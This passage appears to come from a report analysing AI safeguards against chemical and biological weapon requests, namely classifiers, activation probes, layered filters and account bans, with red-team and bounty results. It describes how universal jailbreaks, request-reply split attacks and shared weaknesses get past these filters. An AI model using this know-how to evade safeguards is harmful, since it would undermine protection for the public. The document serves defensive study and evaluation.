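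The system let through 98.3% of the requests for descriptions and safety advice. It blocked 93.9% of requests to make or obtain compounds from the risk lists and held the rest for review. It also blocked or held about a quarter of the requests to make or obtain the comparison compounds, which would heavily burden working chemists. Most of the compounds in its database are medicines and recreational drugs, so these figures are only loosely relevant to chemical weapons.

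OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which dates from 2022, brought learned classifiers to developers who could not train their own. A developer sends text to OpenAI and receives a score for each of several categories, such as hate, self-harm and violence. The service is free, but the developer has to use OpenAI's categories.

In 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a filter that developers could download. According to *Opir* (2026), a paper on a newer safety classifier, Meta made it by further training its 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on examples sorted into six categories of harm. Llama Guard reads a description of the categories along with the conversation and writes "safe" or "unsafe", rather than passing a vector to a linear layer. A developer can in principle change the description, but the training seems to fix the categories fairly firmly. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*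 (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 was difficult to steer when given the content policy of the social network Bluesky.

General filters of this type did poorly on toxin-design requests. In Quan and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 3 caught 84.5% of the original requests but also blocked 11.3% of the harmless ones. It caught between none and about half of the reworded requests.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 for developers who want to write their own rules. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open-weight models trained to label content by reasoning from a developer's policy. Developers can change the filter by editing that policy, without retraining the model. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach for subtle subjects and for developers with few labelled examples. But *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says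 the models can take a lot of time and computing power, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform them.

### How the filters compare

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), revised in November, is the newest broad comparison by people who don't sell filters. It covers 33 systems from 17 developers. Some were built as filters, and others are general chatbot models instructed to act as filters. The best of each kind did about equally well on plainly harmful requests. Qwen3Guard, a specialized filter from the Chinese company Alibaba, caught 94.9% of them and flagged none of 300 harmless requests, taking about a fifth of a second per request. The general model gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5% and took almost four times as long.

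Filters built specially to detect jailbreaks tended to react to a prompt's odd form, regardless of what it asked for. One of them, Lakera Guard, caught 95.3% of harmful prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, but it also flagged 81.9% of harmless prompts in the same style. The typical specialized detector flagged about half of these harmless prompts, compared with 14% for the typical general model.

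Waibl and colleagues also found a surface clue in their own test prompts. A small Mistral model scored suspiciously well, and they realized that another Mistral model had written some of the prompts. After a different model paraphrased those prompts, the small model's detection rate fell from 97% to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely changed. The test requests cover 11 kinds of harm, but only 100 are about CBRN weapons, and borderline cases are left out.

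*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for successive versions of Llama Guard and for newer filters. Three language models supplied the correct labels by majority vote, so a high F1 score means that a filter largely agreed with those models.

| Filter | F1 on requests | F1 on replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 (7B) | 39.9% | 34.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 73.1% | 66.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 66.5% | 62.9% |
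| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 87.0% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 88.4% | 83.6% |
| PolyGuard (8B) | 91.2% | 84.2% |

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared filters on 79,331 samples, most of which tested for toxic language such as insults and profanity, with the material on weapons removed. gpt-oss-safeguard caught only 24.9% of the harmful text, and Llama Guard 4 only 33.3%. But a filter meant to stop dangerous help may reasonably let an insult pass, and a model that applies a written policy can only be as strict as that policy. A company choosing a filter for weapon requests would learn little from either score, and would need to test candidates on such requests and on the harmless ones that most resemble them.

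## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has tested its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, on both weapon requests and harmless chemistry, and has offered outsiders money to break them. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025) introduced a version with one classifier for requests and another for replies. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues described a design that needs much less computation. It reads the request and the reply together and also uses signals from inside the chatbot's model.

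### Turning written rules into training examples

The developers begin with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the filter should block and allow. In Anthropic's example, the filter should allow recipes for mustard but block recipes for mustard gas.

The published constitution for chemical weapons lists a few harmful subjects, such as obtaining or producing the most tightly controlled chemicals, and many more harmless ones. The harmless list includes school chemistry, common medicines and gardening, but also fake IDs and Ponzi schemes. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to help with fraud, but this filter is only for chemical weapons, so it should leave fraud requests for the model to refuse.

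A language model without refusal training then writes requests on every subject in the two lists, along with replies. Another model removes any refusals from the replies. Software produces more examples by translating the existing ones, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The developers also add harmless requests from contractors.

This method needs far less human labelling than collecting real examples, and developers can cover a new threat by editing the list and generating new data. Unlike users of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, they still have to retrain the classifier each time.

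Sharma and colleagues found that adding examples made from the harmless list improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%, probably because these examples showed more precisely where the boundary lay. Classifiers built from a pretrained model also worked better than those built from a finished assistant. An assistant has already learned a broader idea of harm during its refusal training, which makes a narrower rule harder to learn. It may, for example, treat any discussion of explosives as dangerous.

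### Scoring a reply as it streams

The input classifier is a language model prompted with a template that contains the request and a question about whether the conversation is harmful. Its score comes from the probability it assigns to the answer "harmful".

The output classifier's task is harder because chatbots show their replies as they write them, and waiting for the whole reply would leave the user looking at an empty screen. The classifier therefore produces a new score after every token, using a linear layer like the one in BioSafe-Guard. Each score estimates, from the text written so far, whether the complete reply will be harmful.

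Training is difficult because each example has only one label, for the whole reply. Sharma and colleagues at first penalize the score at every token separately, then gradually replace each score with the highest one so far. If the scores for three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the replacements are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. This matches how the filter works in use, since a low score on the third token can't restore a reply that the filter has already cut off.

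A streaming filter can also stop a reply too late. In a test with 10,000 attempted jailbreaks, a language model judged that 117 of the replies, or about 1.2%, already contained harmful information when the filter cut them off.

### What the first version stopped

In the main automated test, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them.

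Claude's trained refusals therefore stopped only 14% of the attacks. The test used only sophisticated prompts, and the researchers had discarded those that failed even against a model with no refusal training, so the figure doesn't measure how often Claude would refuse an ordinary request for a chemical weapon.

A smaller experiment shows how much each layer contributes. The researchers randomly selected a tenth of the prompts that human testers had written in an earlier trial and ran them against four setups.

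| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No refusal training, no classifiers | about 16% |
| Refusal training only | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The first figure is low because testers often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the filters, so even an unprotected model gave nothing harmful. The prompts were also aimed at a system with classifiers. Still, both experiments suggest that once someone uses a jailbreak, most of the protection comes from the filters.

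The classifiers increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. The increase was not statistically significant, so the sample is too small to give a reliable estimate of the effect on users. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. An average exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so most of the added cost came from reading long conversations and attached material.

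False alarms were more common in chemistry. Of 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, Claude itself refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam for language models, but 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level exam. Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer exam questions at the same level of robustness, so some false alarms seem to occur because the classifiers aren't capable enough at advanced chemistry.

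### Paying people to break it

Anthropic was most worried about universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most questions in a dangerous subject. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need reliable help with most of them, so a jailbreak that works on one question but fails on the next is much less useful.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple calculation. Suppose a project has 50 steps, and a novice with an unprotected model completes each one with probability 0.95. The chance of finishing is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%. Now suppose that filters leave the novice with full answers for 60% of the steps and half-detailed answers for the other 40%, and that a half-detailed answer gives only a 50% chance of success. The average chance per step is then

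0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

and the chance of finishing is 0.77⁵⁰, or about 0.0002%. The researchers took the 60% from their most successful tester. They present the model as an illustration only, and it probably exaggerates the benefit, because a real person can notice a mistake, ask again and retry the step.

The first human trial used a prototype that covered all CBRN weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to find security flaws, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. A language model graded each answer against those of an unprotected model, and an answer with at least half as much detail counted as a success.

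No participant got answers to all ten questions. Of 113 reports, nine contained answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, the best participant got six answers across all their reports combined.

However, the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. That is too much for a commercial chatbot, and attackers are far easier to stop when a filter can block so many other users. The researchers later built an improved version covering the same topics that refused about 1.7% of traffic, but the participants never attacked it. The low refusal figure of 0.38 points comes from a third version, which covered only chemical weapons.

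A public challenge in February 2025 was a fairer test, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants who got past at least one question and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four people then did. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

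The winners each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). After answering seven questions, nobody answered the eighth in less than three more hours of work.

The challenge favoured the attackers in two ways. They learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker might have to test it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have fixed weaknesses as they appeared. But fifty hours is not much for a determined group, and people who find a universal jailbreak can pass it on to others who could not have found it themselves.

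Anthropic warns that the filters it put into service in May 2025 may have been easier to get past than the ones in the challenge, because they were smaller and aimed for fewer false alarms. It also set up a permanent bounty of up to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, which comes to at most $520 an hour for 50 hours' work.

### Reading the request and reply together

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, also tested several versions of the classifiers and found universal jailbreaks. After one of these discoveries, Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of fixing only that flaw.

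The first version had a structural weakness because its output classifier checked the reply without the request, and many replies make sense only alongside the question. "Yes, but use twice as much" could be about bread or about something dangerous. Anthropic found attacks in which the reply looked harmless by itself and was clearly dangerous only when read with the request. Such disguises often make the model's answers worse, but attackers may find ones that degrade the answers less.

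The exchange classifier addresses this by reading both sides of the conversation as it scores the reply. In tests with human attackers, serious failures per thousand attempts fell by about half. However, this classifier needed 50% more computing power than the two separate ones, which already used a lot.

### Saving the expensive check for suspicious exchanges

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation required by using a two-stage cascade, in which a lightweight classifier selects the exchanges to be examined by one that needs more computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on filters for Google's models, traces the idea to 2001 research on detecting objects in images, where a quick first check discarded most of the picture.

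If the expensive classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cheap one costs a, and the cheap one passes on a share e of the traffic, the average cost is

a + e × 1

In the two-stage system, the smaller classifier was about a third of the size of the larger one and flagged about 10% of traffic for the larger one to check. If compute scales roughly with size, the system needs less than half the compute of running the larger classifier on everything (1/3 + 0.10 = 0.433).

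The lighter first stage accounts for about 77% of that total (0.333 divided by 0.433). Even if it never passed anything on for further checking, the total would fall by less than a quarter. To reduce it much further, the developers had to find a way to do the first check with less compute.

### A classifier that reads activations

A model's activations can indicate harm even when a jailbreak has prevented a refusal, so a filter can use them. An activation probe is a very small classifier that reads these activations. Because the model computes them anyway, the probe adds almost no computation.

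For each token, the probe takes the activations from every layer of the model and joins them into one long list of numbers, h. It then computes a score with the formula that BioSafe-Guard uses:

z = w · h + b

As before, w holds the learned weights, b is a constant, and the sigmoid turns z into a probability of harm. However, BioSafe-Guard must run a separate language model to produce its h.

For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

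A simple probe has two problems, which Cunningham and colleagues fixed separately. The first is that its score fluctuates from token to token, so a single odd word can trigger a false alarm. To prevent this, they average the score over the last 16 tokens during training. Suppose 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 8. The 8 alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average of −1.375 gives about 20%. In use, the system keeps a running average instead, because that requires storing only one number.

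The other problem is that each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may open with the same harmless sentences as a harmless one. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to give such openings a middling score. The researchers instead weight each token's penalty in proportion to exp(z), where z is the averaged score, so that training concentrates on the tokens where the averaged score is highest.

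If the averaged scores at three points in a harmful exchange are −4, −4 and 3, the last point gets 99.8% of the weight, so training hardly penalizes the probe for treating the earlier text as harmless. If the same scores came from a harmless exchange, nearly all of the weight would still fall on the last point, where the probe was confidently wrong, and training would penalize the false alarm.

Both changes improved the probe, and combining them worked best. The researchers tested it on about 7,000 exchanges that human testers had written to get CBRN information. About 1.4% of the attacks got past a probe that read every layer, which was nearly as good as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. The probe did flag more harmless scientific requests. The testers were also trying to get past other filters when they wrote these attacks, so the test doesn't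 show how well the probe would block attacks designed to beat it.

Besides needing less compute, probes can act sooner. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running probes in live services, notes that the signals they detect are present while the model is still reading the request. A probe could in principle raise an alarm before the model writes anything harmful, which a filter that reads the reply cannot do.

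In a busy service, the servers process tokens from many users in a single pass, so the software running a probe has to match each set of activations to the right conversation. The operator also has to decide whether a reply should continue if the probe fails or takes too long. Bugs in this kind of software can make a good classifier ineffective. During the prototype's trial, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the reply.

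Other developers are making more elaborate probes. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes one that screens for harmful hacking requests and harmful actions by AI agents. It also reads every layer at every token, but it replaces the weighted sum and running average with a small neural network that keeps a memory of earlier tokens.

### Combining the two scores

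In the final system, a probe checks every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If its score is high enough, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, which produces its own score. The system then combines them:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

These are the raw scores, before the sigmoid turns them into probabilities. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, the system blocks anything with a final score above 0.

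| Probe score | Classifier score | Final score | Probability of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.55 | 82% | Blocked |
| 2 | −3 | −0.25 | 44% | Allowed |
| 3 | −1 | 1.20 | 77% | Blocked |

In the middle row, the classifier overrides a false alarm from the probe. In the bottom row, the classifier alone would have allowed the exchange, but the probe's confidence is high enough to block it.

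Combining two filters' scores helps most when the filters make different mistakes. On the human testers' attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The probe and the classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than the two separate classifiers did together. The researchers chose the weights for this comparison using the same attacks on which they reported the results, which would normally make the combination look better than it is. But equal weights did almost as well, so the choice probably made little difference.

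The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. If the probe itself uses almost no compute, the system uses about 0.055 units per exchange, compared with 0.433 for the earlier cascade, a nearly eightfold reduction. Cunningham and colleagues report a similar reduction. Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 classifiers.

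### How much safer the newer systems are

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted a serious failure when an attack got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Relative compute | Production requests refused | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
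| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Probe with classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The saving in compute, about 29-fold compared with the separate classifiers, is easy to believe because it follows from the design. The paper's headline figure of 40-fold is relative to the exchange classifier, which used the most compute of the four.

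How much refusals fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic says they fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38 figure was a percentage-point increase in refusals in a small sample from early 2025. The separate classifiers in the table refused only 0.073% of requests, and compared with them, the final system reduced refusals by about a third. It also refused more requests than the two-stage cascade, about 140 more per million. The final system's 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which it ran on live traffic without blocking anything.

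The failure rates are much less certain because the counts are small. If the final system were as robust as the two-stage cascade, it would average about 1.7 serious failures in 198,000 attempts, and chance alone would produce one or none nearly half the time. The table is therefore not good evidence that the final system is harder to break than the cascade.

The evidence that the newer systems improve on the separate classifiers is somewhat stronger. Together, the three newer systems had 8 failures in about 993,000 attempts, while the separate classifiers had 13 in 695,000. If all four were equally robust, the separate classifiers would do at least this badly only about 4% or 5% of the time. This calculation assumes the attempts were independent, but they weren't, because one person may send thousands of prompts while developing a single attack.

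The tests also differed in which Claude models the systems protected. For the two newest systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with marking guides. These changes probably made the later tests harder on the filters, so the table probably understates the improvement. But the new questions might have been harder to answer, which would have made the tests easier on the filters.

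In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system, and the only serious failure took 30 hours to find. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade either, but testers outside it did. A bounty programme can therefore miss weaknesses that other experts find, so its failure to find a universal jailbreak for the final system is weaker evidence than it first appears. Anthropic also chose the questions, set the pass mark and graded the answers itself.

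Evidence from outside Anthropic suggests that filters have made attacks harder but not impossible. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. In February 2026, a month after the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems". Hours of human work may therefore be a poor measure of how well filters resist an attacker who can automate the search.

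The protection also covers only the subjects developers choose. A classifier trained only on chemical weapons would leave a request about a virus to the model's own refusal training. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker describes a model that testers took about five hours to break on a narrow set of biological requests but about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Anthropic's 2026 biology filters cover more, and they send flagged requests to a less capable model.

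## OpenAI's layers from ChatGPT agent to GPT-6

OpenAI also puts biology filters around its models, and relies heavily on reviewing and banning accounts. It introduced the full set of safeguards in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web, run code and carry out long research tasks. This was the first model OpenAI treated as High capability in biology, meaning it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. But earlier models had come close to the threshold, and OpenAI thought several small improvements together might have crossed it.

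### A topical classifier and a reasoning monitor

OpenAI began by writing a taxonomy of biological information. "Weaponization" covers help that has almost no legitimate use. "High risk dual use" covers help that would make it meaningfully easier to design, modify or spread a self-replicating agent, whether the goal is a vaccine or a weapon. "Low risk dual use" covers general explanations. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all weaponization requests and never to give detailed, actionable help with dual-use topics.

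The filter around the model has two tiers. A small, fast topical classifier checks whether the content is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model assigns the content to a category in the taxonomy, which determines whether the user may see it. The filter checks the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

Anthropic's two-stage cascade saves computation in the same way, but its first stage checks for harm, while OpenAI's checks the topic. A topical classifier sends many harmless questions, including biology homework, to the next stage. But an attacker gains nothing at the first stage by making a request sound innocent if it still sounds like biology.

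### What the recall figures measure

OpenAI reports that the topical classifier had a recall of 96.0% and the reasoning monitor 83.8%. The filter blocks an exchange only if both tiers flag it, so if both figures applied to the same harmful exchanges, the combined recall would be

0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.804

or about 80%. (Rounding the second figure to 84% first gives 81%.) Because both tiers must agree, the reasoning monitor can't catch anything that the topical classifier has missed. Its job is to spare the harmless biology questions.

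The two figures can't really be multiplied, because they come from different tests. OpenAI tested the topical classifier on machine-labeled content resembling ordinary traffic, and chose a threshold that would catch at least 95% of the biology content. The 96% is therefore the share it caught of all biology content, nearly all of which was harmless. A plain request for a biological weapon is probably easier to recognize as biology than the average biology question, but a disguised one may be harder.

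The reasoning monitor's test was much harder. Biology experts hand-labelled the examples, which included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk work. The filter would probably catch more than 80% of plain weapon-making requests, but it could catch far fewer from a skilled attacker.

About a third of what the monitor flagged in this test was permissible. OpenAI accepted this to catch more of the dangerous exchanges, and warned that the filter would sometimes block safe uses.

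The filter matters only when the model fails to refuse. When expert testers tried to extract forbidden information, the model alone gave a safe reply to 87.9% of their prompts. If the filter caught 80% of the remaining 12.1%, about 2.4% of all the prompts would get an unsafe answer. If prompts that got past the model also tended to get past the filter, so that it caught only half of them, about 6% of all the prompts would get an unsafe answer.

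### Pausing a reply for a second check

OpenAI added another layer in July 2026 with GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers for Sol and Terra, the two more capable models. Like Anthropic's probes, these read the model's internal signals. If the signals suggest the model may be about to write something harmful, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. The reply resumes only if the check finds the content harmless.

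Pausing a reply is a mild response to a weak suspicion. If the activation classifier raises a false alarm, the user waits only briefly, provided the second check correctly clears the reply. Anthropic's first output classifier could only cut a reply off or let it continue, so a false alarm meant the user lost the answer.

Pausing may also reduce leaks. In ChatGPT agent, forbidden information could briefly appear in a summary of the model's reasoning even when the filter later blocked the final answer. OpenAI thought these summaries were unlikely to contain enough detail to be dangerous.

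OpenAI uses pausing only in higher-risk situations, but the two-tier filter still checks every conversation and now covers chemistry as well as biology. On Sol and Terra, the first tier consists of topical classifiers that read activations and an updated version of the older classifiers. If any of them flags content, that content goes to the reasoning monitor, which is similar to gpt-oss-safeguard.

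OpenAI deliberately makes the filter stricter than the model's own refusals. The filter blocks some help that the model might otherwise give a biologist with dual-use laboratory work, such as troubleshooting experiments with respiratory viruses. OpenAI writes in *Path to Astra* (2026), a post mainly about cybersecurity, that the extra checks can "slow, pause, or stop legitimate work".

In a test built from difficult biology cases, the whole filter caught 94.8% of the examples. The 80% figure came from different examples, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the filter improved. OpenAI reports that the reasoning monitor itself performed about as well as the one for the previous model, GPT-5.5.

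### Refusals with the filters switched off

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, kept this filter design, but the model's own refusals changed more. The table combines biology results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), all measured without filters.

| Model | Severe requests handled safely | Dual-use requests handled safely | Harmless requests answered | Severe jailbreak prompts resisted |
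|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% | 98.2% |

Without filters, GPT-5.6 Sol handled most severe requests safely but resisted only about a tenth of the jailbreak prompts, so the filters had to provide nearly all the protection against those prompts. Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar results. GPT-6 Astra, also without filters, resisted almost all of the jailbreak prompts tested on Sol, which suggests that refusal training can stop far more jailbreaks than the earlier results implied.

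The comparison favours Astra, because attacker models had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, so the model hadn't simply learned to recognize one attacker's style. But an attacker that adapts to Astra would presumably do better.

OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from accounts the company considers risky, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The model itself could therefore refuse one person's question and answer the same question from someone else.

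SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on BioTIER, the set of prompts written by specialists. OpenAI reports that the system refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. The test counts both filter blocks and evasive answers from the model as refusals, so it can't show which layer was responsible.

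Before GPT-6.2 Astra's release in November 2026, SecureBio tested variants of the model with and without its biology classifiers. One of its benchmarks consists of requests for help evading the screening meant to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with the classifiers switched off rarely refused these requests, while the variants with full production safeguards always did. So at that stage, the refusals on this task came almost entirely from the filters.

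Earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused such requests without the classifiers, so the weakness was new. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Someone testing only the finished product would have seen consistent refusals and had no reason to suspect that one layer was barely working.

### What happens to the account

Blocking one answer doesn't stop a person from trying again, so OpenAI also looks for patterns in how an account behaves. If an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI says it may review the account, monitor it more closely, block more of its requests, restrict its access to advanced biology or invite the user to apply for vetted access. In more serious cases it suspends or bans the account, and in extreme cases it may notify the police.

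Many people use OpenAI's models through another company's product. That company can attach an identifier to each user's requests, so OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the whole company.

OpenAI tested enforcement on the people it had hired to attack ChatGPT agent. For two days it sent their traffic through the normal review process. Every active tester was queued for human review, and staff banned all of them. This shows that the process can catch people who attack constantly, but an attacker who spread a few careful questions over several months would be harder to notice.

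Some researchers have good reasons to ask the questions that cause these flags. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research gives organizations more detailed answers on dual-use work after the company vets the institution and its intended use. The filter still blocks the most dangerous help, and monitoring continues. OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" in a dual-use field and presents vetted access as a partial remedy. The programme also adds a risk, because the system's safety then depends partly on how well each organization protects its access.

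### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute began testing OpenAI's biology safeguards in May 2025 and had much better access than an ordinary attacker. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) lists what the company provided:

- prototypes of the safeguards
- models with some of their guardrails removed
- the internal policy on biological misuse
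- the reasoning that the monitors wrote while judging an exchange

OpenAI also switched off account bans and, at times, individual safeguards so that the institute could examine the parts separately.

Over four rounds of testing and repair, the institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched all seven. By the time GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the institute had submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Some weaknesses were in the product's configuration, which let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation, so a better classifier would not have fixed them.

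The institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI said a real attacker would therefore probably have been banned before finishing. This prediction is reasonable but untested, because bans were switched off during the tests.

Other testers attacked ChatGPT agent before its release. Sixteen specialists with relevant PhDs made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI either fixed these or decided that its policy allowed the content. FAR.AI spent 40 hours on the system and found three vulnerabilities, each of which got past some layers but not all. It judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

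The institute's newest public result on how much effort it takes to defeat OpenAI's safeguards is about cybersecurity on GPT-5.6. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours, and expected further testing to find more. The jailbreaks didn't appear to make the model less capable. An outsider would probably need longer, because the testers could again see the monitor's reasoning, the exact policy and live feedback from the classifiers.

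The hours it took to break the cybersecurity filter can't be used to estimate how long breaking the biology filter would take. The cybersecurity filter caught 80.6% of its own test examples, compared with 94.8% for the biology filter. But the two share the same design, and the result shows that experts who know how a layered system of this kind works can still break it quickly.

### Why OpenAI thinks imperfect layers are enough

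OpenAI doesn't expect its filters to catch everything. Like Anthropic, it relies on the fact that making a weapon takes many steps. It expects an attacker to need tailored help over weeks or months, and each request gives OpenAI another chance to refuse or block it, or to ban the user.

A simple model shows what this argument depends on. Suppose each request gets a useful answer with probability s, and each failed request leads to a ban with probability b. The attacker keeps asking until one or the other happens, so the chance of getting a useful answer before a ban is

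s / (s + (1 − s) × b)

If s is 5% and b is 10%, this is about 34%. An attacker who needs ten such answers must succeed ten times in a row, and the chance of that is 0.345¹⁰, or about 1 in 42,000.

Without bans, b is zero and the filters only slow the attacker down. The attacker always succeeds eventually, after about 200 requests on average. Bans are also much less effective if people can open new accounts, because the answers they got from the old ones remain useful. With the same numbers, an attacker with unlimited accounts would succeed after losing about 19 of them. OpenAI says it tries to detect banned users who return, but it doesn't publish how often it succeeds.

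A universal jailbreak weakens the argument further because it makes every step easier. If s rises to 90%, the chance of getting all ten answers from one account is about 90%. OpenAI, like Anthropic, therefore focuses on universal jailbreaks.

An attacker might also avoid the filters by combining answers that each look harmless. OpenAI considers this risk low, citing an experiment in which people without a biology background took hour-long quizzes about producing two known agents. With ChatGPT agent, the average score was 50.5% on one quiz and 36.9% on the other. With only a search engine and other ordinary resources, the averages were 44.7% and 37.8%. The study was too small to detect anything but a large effect, and an hour is much shorter than the weeks or months in OpenAI's own account of the threat.

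### When the layers fail together

The main objection to this reasoning is that the layers may have the same weaknesses. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 contain some evidence of this. The biology filter caught 87.7% of the test examples when judging prompts and 89.7% when judging replies. If the misses were unrelated, the two checks together would miss

0.123 × 0.103 ≈ 0.013

or 1.3% of the examples. The reported overall recall of 94.8% means that they missed 5.2%, about four times as many. This assumes that all three figures come from the same examples and that a flag on either the prompt or the reply counts as a catch. The second assumption is probably right, since the overall figure is higher than both of the others and so can't be their average.

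The taxonomy is one likely cause of shared failures, because OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT agent, build the filters and choose accounts for review. If it classifies a dangerous kind of help as low-risk, the model may give that help, the monitor may allow it and the account may never come up for review. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers to make their mistakes less alike, but this can't correct an error in the taxonomy they share.

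FAR.AI raised a related concern about ChatGPT agent. Its defences relied so heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use that FAR.AI called this monitoring "a potential single point of failure". FAR.AI still thought monitoring the reasoning was better than monitoring only the final answer, because the reasoning can reveal what the model is trying to do.

Extra layers still help when their failures are related, but they help less. Even with the overlap, checking both prompts and replies for GPT-5.6 left about half as many misses as checking replies alone. In the early tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, the filters kept blocking requests that the model had largely stopped refusing. The universal attacks that the institute found are more worrying because each one defeated the model's refusals and the filters at the same time.

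## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one model under two sets of filters

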